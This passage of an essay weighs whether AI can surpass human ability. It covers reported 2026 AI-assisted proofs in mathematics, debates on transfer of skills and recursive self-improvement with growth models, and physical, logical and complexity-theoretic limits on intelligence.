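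Test designers usually choose problems that current models fail and that a computer can score. Scores on a new test then start near zero and have plenty of room to rise. These results are strong evidence against a general barrier at the human level for tasks of this kind, but they don't reveal where a higher barrier might be. Ord gives the equation for growth that eventually levels off:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

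If AI capability follows a logistic curve, then at a tenth of the level at which growth stops, it still grows at 90 percent of its initial percentage rate. Fast growth today is therefore compatible with a plateau only a few times higher than today's capability, or with one a million times higher.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

A famous open problem tests the human-data limit better than an exam does, because no human text contains the answer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof by an internal AI system that such a flow can stop being smooth.

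The result is narrower than the announcement implied. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) states the theorem that, for any viscosity, a smooth outside force, limited in space and time, can drive a fluid from rest until its speed grows without limit within a finite time, while its total energy stays bounded. This covers two of the four alternatives in the official prize problem, both of which allow an outside force. It leaves open whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem.

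Lei and Ren (2026) explain the construction in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*. It starts with a swirling flow that collapses towards a point and speeds up. This flow lacks some of the momentum transfer that the equations require, so rapidly oscillating pulses supply the rest. The surrounding flow amplifies each pulse, and then viscosity damps it. Repeated corrections reduce the remaining errors until only a smooth force is left. The speed grows at least as fast as 1/√(1 − t) as the time t approaches 1, so it rises at least about tenfold each time the remaining time falls by a factor of 100.

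OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, copies of a model that can use tools and work through many steps unaided. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the run took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, and cites an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for it. *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* (International Business Times) reports that about 100 agents had earlier spent 50 hours on the related Euler equations, and that the agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted. More than half of the output therefore went to other problems.

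The agents also had human work to build on. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for producing such breakdowns with rougher forces. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working with AI, extended it to smooth forces for the Euler equations. OpenAI began its run after hearing rumours of that work, which would have suggested that the problem could now be solved. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on his and Alpöge's drafts, and OpenAI denied it. Lei and Ren describe the mathematics as substantially different, because the earlier constructions amplify finer and finer layers of oscillation, while OpenAI's uses pulses to supply missing momentum to a collapsing flow.

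Outsiders have examined the proof but have not finished evaluating it. Another AI model spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the problem "apparently" settled and the evaluation process "deliberately unhurried".

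A Lean check covers only the statement and proof in the code, which might differ from the version written for people. Hansen raised this objection to the Navier–Stokes proof in the title of an October paper, cited in *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026). Lei and Ren wrote a two-part account of the argument for human readers, changing some of its steps. They claim no original contribution and are not acting as referees, but a serious error would have been hard to miss in such detailed work. Together with the Lean check, their account makes the theorem very likely to be correct.

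### The Riemann hypothesis

A more famous result followed on 20 November, when Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had developed the proof with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. If it is true, the count of prime numbers stays as close as possible to the formula that predicts it. In August, Anthropic had reported that a version of Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the line from about 42 percent to more than 66 percent.

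The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code, and specialists certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several programs written in different languages checked the logic. This is much better evidence of correctness than there was for the Navier–Stokes proof when OpenAI announced it.

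The proof does not show that AI could have done the work alone. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge directed Claude towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. No person yet fully understands the proof. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute expected the journey to human understanding to be "arduous" and announced no decision on the prize.

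On the same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that they had not yet released a data file needed to check one of the main steps, so outsiders could not fully verify the claim.

The Riemann proof is the strongest evidence that training on human data does not limit models to human-level mathematics. Generations of experts had failed to find a proof, so a model that could only reproduce what people already knew would have had none to copy.

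### Where answers are hard to check

AI has done less well at research where judging the results is itself difficult. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

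Two cases is a small sample, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. The result may also soon be out of date. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a failure is evidence about one model at one time, and that later models have often overcome such limitations within months. Still, good engineering alongside unacceptable research is what we would expect if reinforcement learning mainly improves the parts of a job that a program can check.

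Gusev and Bernal Neira obtained better results from their own swarms of agents, which they gave a topic but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents produced paper drafts and proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimated that reviewing everything would take months. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46 percent of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time they saved checking its output.

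The lack of a reliable check on answers causes problems in training as well as in use. If people or another model must grade the answers, training rewards whatever persuades the grader, and a grader of human ability may not recognise a superhuman answer. Progress is also hard to measure, because a model could become much better at devising strategy or choosing research questions without scoring higher on any test. The absence of clear superhuman results in these fields is therefore weaker evidence of a plateau than a flat score on a reliable test would be. Forecasting falls between these fields and those with reliable tests, because predictions can eventually be checked against events.

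### One ability or many separate skills?

The economist Robin Hanson argued in November 2026 that skill at mathematics probably does not carry over to everything else. If it did, the shortage of checkable answers would not matter much. Hanson accepts that a country could do well by training all its students in mathematics and giving the best of them its most important jobs, because people who are good at mathematics tend to learn other hard things well. But he argues that a country that trained its people mainly in mathematics and sold their advice to the world would stay poor, because there is little demand for the advice and mathematical skill does little to raise productivity in other professions.

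Hanson asks how many dimensions intelligence has. A system might learn a few general methods that speed up all further learning, or it might have to learn a great many tasks one by one. He thinks cleverer people mostly have better brain hardware, which lets them apply the same large inheritance of specific skills faster and more reliably. If he is right, an AI that became vastly superhuman at mathematics and code would not learn most other jobs much faster than before. He expects such an AI to take decades to spread through the economy.

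Hanson's explanation of human differences is a difficulty for his argument because it allows for broad gains in machines. If better brain hardware makes a person quicker at everything, a larger or more efficient model might also improve at everything. His argument is stronger against the idea that extra training in mathematics will improve performance in other work.

Some evidence suggests that AI skills transfer broadly across tasks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, and a single index of capability would make little sense if they didn't. This correlation may arise partly because the companies with the most money train their models on a wide range of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is more informative because it requires a system to learn new rules during the test. The rise in scores from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in six months is hard to explain if models acquire only separate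 skills. But the test environments are games with clear goals, and developers can train models on similar ones.

A better test would be to give a model extensive extra training in mathematics, then measure how much practice it needs to learn a very different skill, such as negotiating a contract. If it needed as much practice as a model without the extra training, Hanson would be right about transfer, and developers would need new data and new ways of checking answers for each field. AI would then pass human level one field at a time. Programming would still be a special case because, as Chalmers argued, progress in it can lead to further progress.

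## Will AI research get harder faster than AI gets better at it?

AI companies build AI by writing programs and running experiments on computers. An AI that became very good at both could speed up its own development, even if its skill carried over to nothing else. But while each improvement gives the developers a better researcher, it also uses up an idea, so the ideas that remain are harder to find. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger and slows down if the second is.

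In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this with a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, the neutron count levelled off each time it rose while k was below 1. When k reached 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down.

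Suppose that each step of progress in AI leads to k further steps. If k is 0.5, one step leads to half a step, then a quarter, then an eighth, so the total never exceeds two steps. If k is 0.9, the total approaches ten. If k is 1 or more, progress continues until something lowers k below 1.

Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. In a "fizzle", k is well below 1, and even millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would. In a "combustion", k is just above 1, and AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", AI quickly improves its own software or gets more computers, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky argues for the explosion, but he admits that nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate k as Fermi did.

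### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves called their argument for a slowdown the complexity brake. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected superhuman AI to transform the world by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that faster computers are not enough, because human-level AI also needs the right software. Developers could get it by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought understanding the brain would take far too long. They wrote, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), that the brain's structure is getting harder to understand as scientists learn more, because each closer look reveals more variation.

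Progress in AI has not depended on a detailed theory of the brain. Developers made language models without one, so the difficulty of neuroscience did little to hold them back.

A similar problem could still slow AI research. As a field grows, newcomers need longer to learn it, and each of them masters a smaller part. But this comes largely from the limits of human memory and lifespan. Yudkowsky points out that every person has to start learning from nothing, whereas people can copy what a machine has learned. If AI took over the research, the growth of the field would therefore slow progress less.

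### Loops that already exist

François Chollet's 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* observes that self-improving systems are common. Better factory robots can make better factory robots, and an empire that conquers territory gains the means to conquer more. None has grown explosively, because some other part of the system became a bottleneck or opponents reacted. Chollet considers science the closest existing thing to a self-improving AI, and he thinks it has advanced at a steady rate, with physicists achieving about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

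He also argues that no individual could build a human-level AI, because that takes a civilisation, with its books, computers and accumulated knowledge. He concludes that no single AI could build a better AI either.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He argues that AlphaGo Zero overtook in three days what people had learned about Go over centuries, which would have been impossible if no single system could get further than a civilisation. This disproves the general rule, but the rule may still hold for designing AI. Practising Go takes little computation, whereas an AI that designs other AIs has to train each design to find out how well it works.

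Chollet claims that self-improving systems never grow exponentially in practice. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops can be slow, as in investments that earn interest, or fast, as in atomic bombs. He adds that world economic output has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck, because people find ways around them. The economy is a good counterexample to Chollet's claim, but by Yudkowsky's own classification it is an example of combustion, so it doesn't show that an explosion is likely.

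They agree more about science. In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky broadly accepts that scientific progress has recently been steady, and in 2013 he suspected that many fields were making constant progress each year despite exponentially growing investment. He blames these diminishing returns on human institutions, which a single AI would not have, but he also mentions a simpler explanation, that later problems are harder. AIs doing research could avoid the diminishing returns if institutions are the cause, but they will face the same difficulty as humans if the problems themselves are harder.

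### Ideas that get harder to find

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) defends the second explanation. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. A more skilful angler catches more fish but still runs out of easy ones, so Thorstad expects research to get harder for machines as well as people.

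The best-known evidence for this view comes from computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

Thorstad gives similar examples from other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, while crop yield growth fell by 15 percent. The drug figures partly reflect the rising cost of clinical trials, which can make research more expensive even when good ideas are no harder to find.

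Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. Ordinary exponential growth could take decades to get there. If intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In a model by Nick Bostrom, the same growth takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim of accelerating growth needs extraordinary evidence. Ed Felten, in his chess posts for Princeton's CITP, also put the burden of proof on those who predict an intelligence explosion.

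Thorstad finds the existing evidence weak. David Chalmers had supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, arguing that a relatively small advantage in ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easiest ideas were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

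In Bostrom's more detailed argument, the rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by recalcitrance, his term for the difficulty of the next improvement. He gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, including the possibility of training an AI on a much larger library. Thorstad accepts that such gains are plausible but sees no reason to expect them to continue for long enough.

Rapid growth often ends. The world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

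These arguments are strongest against machines that exceed people by as much as people exceed mice, and weaker against superintelligence as Genewein and colleagues define it, an AI that outperforms a large group of experts. Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument relies on many rounds of improvement, over which even a small decline in productivity would add up. But the AI's gains in research ability would also add up over those rounds, so we need a way to compare them with the decline in productivity.

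### A model of the race

Charles Jones published a model in 1995 that economists still use for this comparison. Let A be the level of technology and L the amount of research labour. Then

growth of A per year = d × L^a × A^(1−b)

The constant d is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent a, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If a is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. The exponent b measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a fixed number of researchers improve technology by the same percentage every year. If b is above 0, that percentage falls as technology advances, so sustaining exponential growth requires a growing number of researchers.

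AI changes the model because better technology can supply more labour. Ord describes a 2026 version by Tom Davidson and three co-authors, in which A is the efficiency of AI software and AI can do research as well as a person can. The amount of labour is then L = C × A, where C is computing power. If AI becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. With C fixed, the equation becomes

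growth of A per year = d × C^a × A^(1+a−b)

Each doubling of A takes less time than the one before if the exponent on A is above 1, and more time if it is below 1. Which of these happens therefore depends on whether a is greater than b.

The table shows two cases. In both, a is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| | b = 0.4 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent on A | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Second doubling | 0.93 years | 1.23 years |
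| Fifth doubling | 0.76 years | 2.30 years |
| Tenth doubling | 0.54 years | 6.50 years |
| All ten doublings | 7.5 years | 30.3 years |

In the first case, growth accelerates, and A would become infinite after about 15 years if the equation held that long. In the second, growth is slower than exponential, although A still rises a thousandfold in 30 years. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so evidence of diminishing returns can't settle the question unless it also shows that returns diminish fast enough to outweigh the extra labour.

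Moore's law is the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about three-million-fold, while the research effort needed to keep that pace rose only eighteen-fold. For growth to stay steady in Jones's model, L^a must rise as fast as A^b, where L is research effort and A is the transistor count, so b is only about a fifth of a. Human engineers did this research, so better chips did not automatically supply more labour. If better chips had increased research labour in proportion to the transistor count, the exponent on A would have been 1 + 0.8a, and progress would have accelerated into an explosion even though ideas were getting harder to find.

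Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that chips had improved much faster than Intel's investment in research had grown. He also considered what would happen if the engineers ran on the chips they designed. If the first doubling of computer speed took 18 months, the second would take 9 and the third 4.5, and speeds would become infinite after 36 months. He did not believe this would happen, but he thought that faster engineers would produce a faster Moore's law.

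The calculation leaves out new chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and take time to build, however fast the engineers think. The exponents may also differ for AI software, which Davidson and his co-authors model. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this the software feedback loop and treats it as one of several possible loops.

Fixing C makes the software loop easier to study, but it hides the fact that AIs doing research need chips to test their ideas as well as to think. If developers already have more ideas than they can test, adding researchers will achieve much less than the model predicts. But if the supply of chips grows, progress could be faster than it predicts.

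### How short can each cycle get?

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but developers improve AI in steps. They train a model, use it to help design the next one and then train that. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

A finite number of finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, so for growth to become infinite by a certain date, AI would have to go through infinitely many cycles of improvement before then. The cycles would have to shrink towards zero. If the first takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many cycles fit into four years. If they instead take one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but too slowly. Their total length has no limit, so growth can't become infinite by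 any particular date.

If the cycles shrink fast enough, the size of each improvement hardly matters, because even adding the same fixed amount to A each time would make A infinite in a finite time. If the cycles have a minimum length, finite improvements can't do this, however large they are.

Ord thinks each round of AI improvement very likely has a minimum length. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and improving the main training process takes months. An AI might rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model itself stayed the same. Ord therefore thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines replaced people in the research, then settle at a fast exponential rate and eventually level off.

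This result rules out infinite growth but allows very fast growth. If each cycle doubled A and took at least a month, A could grow about 4,000-fold a year. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year over the past decade. Ord notes that even without this kind of acceleration, AI that made research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year.

He also warns that models of this kind describe efficiency, not intelligence. If A rises a hundredfold, the same chips can run a hundred times as many copies of the same AI, which Ord calls a labour explosion. This understates the possible effect in one respect, because the copies could also work on making AI more intelligent. But developers might improve efficiency without limit and still not get an AI that is superhuman at tasks where no program can judge the answers.

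The model is also hard to test. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on returns at levels that AI has not yet reached, so measurements over a limited period can't confirm infinite growth or rule it out. Small errors in a or b can also reverse the prediction. If a is 0.5, growth accelerates when b is 0.45 and slows when b is 0.55, and nobody can measure either number that precisely.

### What the measurements of 2026 show

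Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, estimated in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. According to a summary on Noah Smith's blog, Noahpinion, he relies on evidence that AI can do only short pieces of research alone, that each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. If we treat his estimate as a value of k, it is between 0.1 and 0.2. AI would then speed up research, but the effect would soon fade, because each step of progress would lead to only 0.11 to 0.25 further steps in total.

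Naam's evidence about short tasks comes from OpenAI, which recorded how often its models completed research tasks with and without human help, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length had barely changed by July.

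Naam estimated from GPT-5.6 Sol's score on Epoch's Capabilities Index that the model should succeed 80 percent of the time on METR coding tasks that take people about four hours. That is 16 times as long as OpenAI's figure. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but concludes that real AI research is far harder than the benchmarks suggest.

OpenAI's figures may understate what its models can do alone, because a researcher may step in to save time when the model would eventually have succeeded. People also tend to give better models harder work, so a flat line could hide improvement if a 15-minute task in July was harder than one in January. But these figures are more relevant than coding tests because they come from the work that a self-improving AI would have to do. Long research projects also consist of many short tasks, so frequent failures on short tasks are a serious obstacle.

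Anthropic's figures measure how people and AI divide the work. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Naam points out that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, which is a reason for caution. Even so, the increase is large, and it is consistent with the fourfold gain in output that the median respondent reported in Anthropic's staff poll.

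According to Noahpinion, METR tried to measure how much AI is speeding up AI progress, using Anthropic's internal data and the company's own capability index rather than Epoch's public one. METR found that progress had accelerated in late 2025 and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It then guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. That figure is a judgement, whereas the finding that progress accelerated comes from data, though outsiders can't check most of it.

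The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas compared AI progress with spending and found that progress had accelerated, but each unit of it cost more than the last. They also estimated an economic model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Progress can accelerate while each unit becomes more expensive, if spending grows fast enough. Garicano and Imas's conclusion also concerns b, but an explosion depends on how b compares with a. METR's figure is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress, not its share of all progress. If an index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 15, and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI would account for 4 of the 15 points, or about a quarter of all progress. That would be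 a stronger effect than Naam's estimate implies, but still much too weak to sustain itself.

Naam saw no sign that AI progress has sped up recently, while METR found a speedup inside Anthropic. Both could be right, because they used different indexes and Anthropic may have improved faster than the field as a whole. Anthropic may also have seen the effect of its newest models before they appeared in public results.

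The term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. Naam distinguishes five meanings, from AI that makes human researchers more productive to a runaway loop that leads to superintelligence, and cites a guide by Tom Cunningham that covers many more. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that AI makes researchers more productive, but Naam's estimate is an argument against a runaway loop.

### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

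Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, expects the loop to become much stronger. In the argument Noahpinion quotes, he notes that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but solved a famous open problem in 2026. He thinks AI research resembles the mathematics AI does best, because it rewards great persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and because a computer can check its results. Patel argues that where models can practise thousands of times on checkable problems, they have gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years.

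He expects the effect on research to be large. AI already works about ten times as fast as a person, and it can work all 168 hours of the week, about four times a normal working week. Each automated researcher could therefore do roughly 50 times as much work as a human one. These researchers could also build tens of thousands of times more practice environments for training the next models.

Computers can check the results of some AI research, such as whether a program makes training faster. That gives this research an advantage over fields such as management, where people may disagree for years about whether a decision was good.

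But checking a result in AI research can take much more computing power than checking a proof. A computer can verify a formal proof without running any experiment. To find out whether a new training method produces a better model, developers have to train one, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. They may need many large training runs to find out which idea was good. Choosing what to test also requires judgement, which may be why the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did better at the engineering than at the research.

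Yudkowsky also expects some of the extra work to be lost. In his MIRI reply, he suggested that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be only 50 times faster. In Jones's model, that guess corresponds to a value of about 0.57 for a, close to the 0.5 in the table.

If a is 0.5, Patel's fifty-fold increase in labour would make AI research about seven times faster at first. That pace would hold or increase only if further gains in efficiency added labour fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find, which again requires b to be no larger than a. If computing power for experiments is already the main bottleneck, a is smaller, so the initial speed-up would be smaller and further acceleration less likely.

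## What do physics, logic and computational complexity rule out?

Even if AI research keeps accelerating, AI cannot improve forever, because every mind has to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list the main limits in a table. Physics limits how fast signals travel, how little energy a computation can use, how many operations a kilogram of matter can perform and how much information fits into a given space. Logic makes some questions impossible for any computer to answer, and complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, rules out others for any computer that people could build. The table also includes limits outside the mind, such as the time that experiments take.

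All these limits are real, but they matter to the dispute only if some of them lie close to the human level.

### Physical limits

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second, and no signal can go faster. A mind spread over the whole Earth would need at least 67 milliseconds to send a signal to the opposite side along the surface. But even the faster nerve fibres carry signals at only about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine could be hundreds of kilometres wide and still send a signal from end to end in the time a signal takes to cross a brain.

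The limits on speed and storage are even more remote. Hans Bremermann calculated in the 1960s that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10^50 bits a second. Under Jacob Bekenstein's bound, which comes from the physics of black holes, an object with the mass and size of a brain can hold at most about 10^42 bits. A brain has at most about 10^15 synapses, the connections between its neurons. Even if each stored several bits, the bound would be more than 10^25 times the total.

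The energy limit is closer. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes at least this much energy:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, E is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second at E joules per bit.

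To compare that with real brains and chips, we must convert bits into arithmetic operations. Suppose, as a rough guess, that each operation erases 1,000 bits. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 operations a second were more likely than not enough to match what a brain does, though his range ran from 10^13 to 10^17. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second on 700 watts.

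| What 20 watts would power | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| H100 chips | 3 × 10^13 |
| A human brain (Carlsmith's central figure) | 10^15 |
| A computer at Landauer's limit | 7 × 10^18 |

On these figures, the limit is about 7,000 times what the brain achieves and about 250,000 times what the chip achieves. If each operation erased only 16 bits, both gaps would be about 60 times larger.

Physics therefore allows hardware far more efficient than a brain, but that doesn't show that anyone can build it. Chips have to move data along wires and keep their signals well above random thermal noise, and both take much more energy than the physical minimum. Even if someone could build such hardware, how much cleverer the extra operations made a machine would depend on its algorithms.

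A machine also doesn't have to be efficient to outdo a brain, because it can use more power. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains. If all that power went to H100s, they would perform as many operations as 1.4 million brains, again using Carlsmith's central figure.

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could avoid it. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that such a computer is possible in principle, but nobody has yet built a competitive one.

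### Questions that no program can answer

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a program, H, existed, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then stops if H outputs "runs for ever" and runs for ever if H outputs "stops". H would then be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Kurt Gödel had proved a related result in 1931, that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

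A superintelligence could not get round either theorem. But Turing's theorem rules out only a method that works in every case, and particular cases can still be settled. For example, a program can search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis and stop if it finds one. Until November 2026, nobody knew whether such a program would stop. The proof that Alpöge developed with Claude shows that it would not.

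These theorems would give people an advantage over machines only if human thought did something that no computer can do. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that it does, and that undiscovered physics explains how. Nobody has found such physics, and his view has become harder to defend now that computers prove theorems that generations of mathematicians tried and failed to prove.

### Problems that take too long

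A computer could solve many problems in principle, but only after an impractical amount of work. In the problem 3-SAT, we have n yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables, and want to know whether any combination of values satisfies every condition. The obvious method tries all 2^n combinations.

A million is about 2^20. If a problem needs 2^n steps, a computer a million times more powerful can therefore handle an n that is larger by only 20. The effect of extra computing power depends heavily on how the work grows:

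| Steps needed | Largest n with 10^12 steps | Largest n with 10^18 steps |
|---|---|---|
| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2^n | about 40 | about 60 |

P is the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. NP is the class of problems where a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one seems to take much longer. 3-SAT is in NP, and a fast method for it would give fast methods for every other problem in NP. Most experts believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

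Naam used this kind of reasoning against an intelligence explosion in an earlier essay. He pointed out that chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s and still find molecules hard to simulate. Designing minds might be similar. If a mind of intelligence I takes I² units of work to design, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could build a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as those designers, which is about 70 percent of its own intelligence.

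Gwern Branwen quotes this calculation in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and replies that it can't be right, because the AI could copy itself with almost no effort and get a successor with 100 percent of its intelligence. The calculation also assumes fixed computing power, but an AI might acquire more.

### Why hard problems often have good answers

Branwen breaks the wider complexity argument into steps: most important tasks belong to the hard complexity classes, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals can; solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards; and these extra rewards never accumulate into a large advantage. The argument depends on every step, and he disputes nearly all of them.

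Complexity theory usually describes the worst case, and typical cases can be far easier. Branwen cites a planning program that turned a satellite-scheduling task into a SAT problem with almost 20 million variables, far too many to try every combination, and found a solution in 14.5 seconds. Finding a protein's shape, one of Naam's examples, may take exponential time in the worst case, but DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well without simulating how they fold.

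An approximate answer is also often good enough. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long. According to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026), researchers had shown by June that no route could be more than 69 units shorter, a saving of less than 0.01%. A delivery company would have had no reason to wait for proof that Helsgaun's route was the shortest, which took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer.

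People can also change the problem. A warehouse robot may be worse than a person at finding its way around, but it doesn't need to be good at this if the owner puts barcodes on the floor.

Branwen also disputes the step about rewards, arguing that a slightly better solution can win a whole contest and that small advantages can add up over many decisions, as they do when a chess program plays a match against Carlsen.

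These replies are convincing for planning and design, where a good answer is nearly as useful as the best one. They are weaker for encryption, because cryptographers design ciphers so that typical cases are hard and a nearly correct key is useless. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values. Even if an ordinary computer erased only one bit per key, Landauer's limit implies that trying them all would take the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10^22 years. No amount of intelligence would make that search practical, but an attacker may not need to do it. Branwen notes that America's National Security Agency has obtained secrets by stealing keys, exploiting software bugs and intercepting computers in the post to tamper with them.

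### Limits that rest on conjectures

Researchers have proved few of the limits in complexity theory outright. Many of the others depend on the exponential time hypothesis, an unproven conjecture that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and ε is some constant above zero.

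On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which refutes the hypothesis but not an older conjecture from 1990. The older conjecture implies that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to n^0.99 or any other fixed power of n below 1. Brunner and colleagues show that many results that relied on the newer hypothesis still hold under the older one with almost the same numbers.

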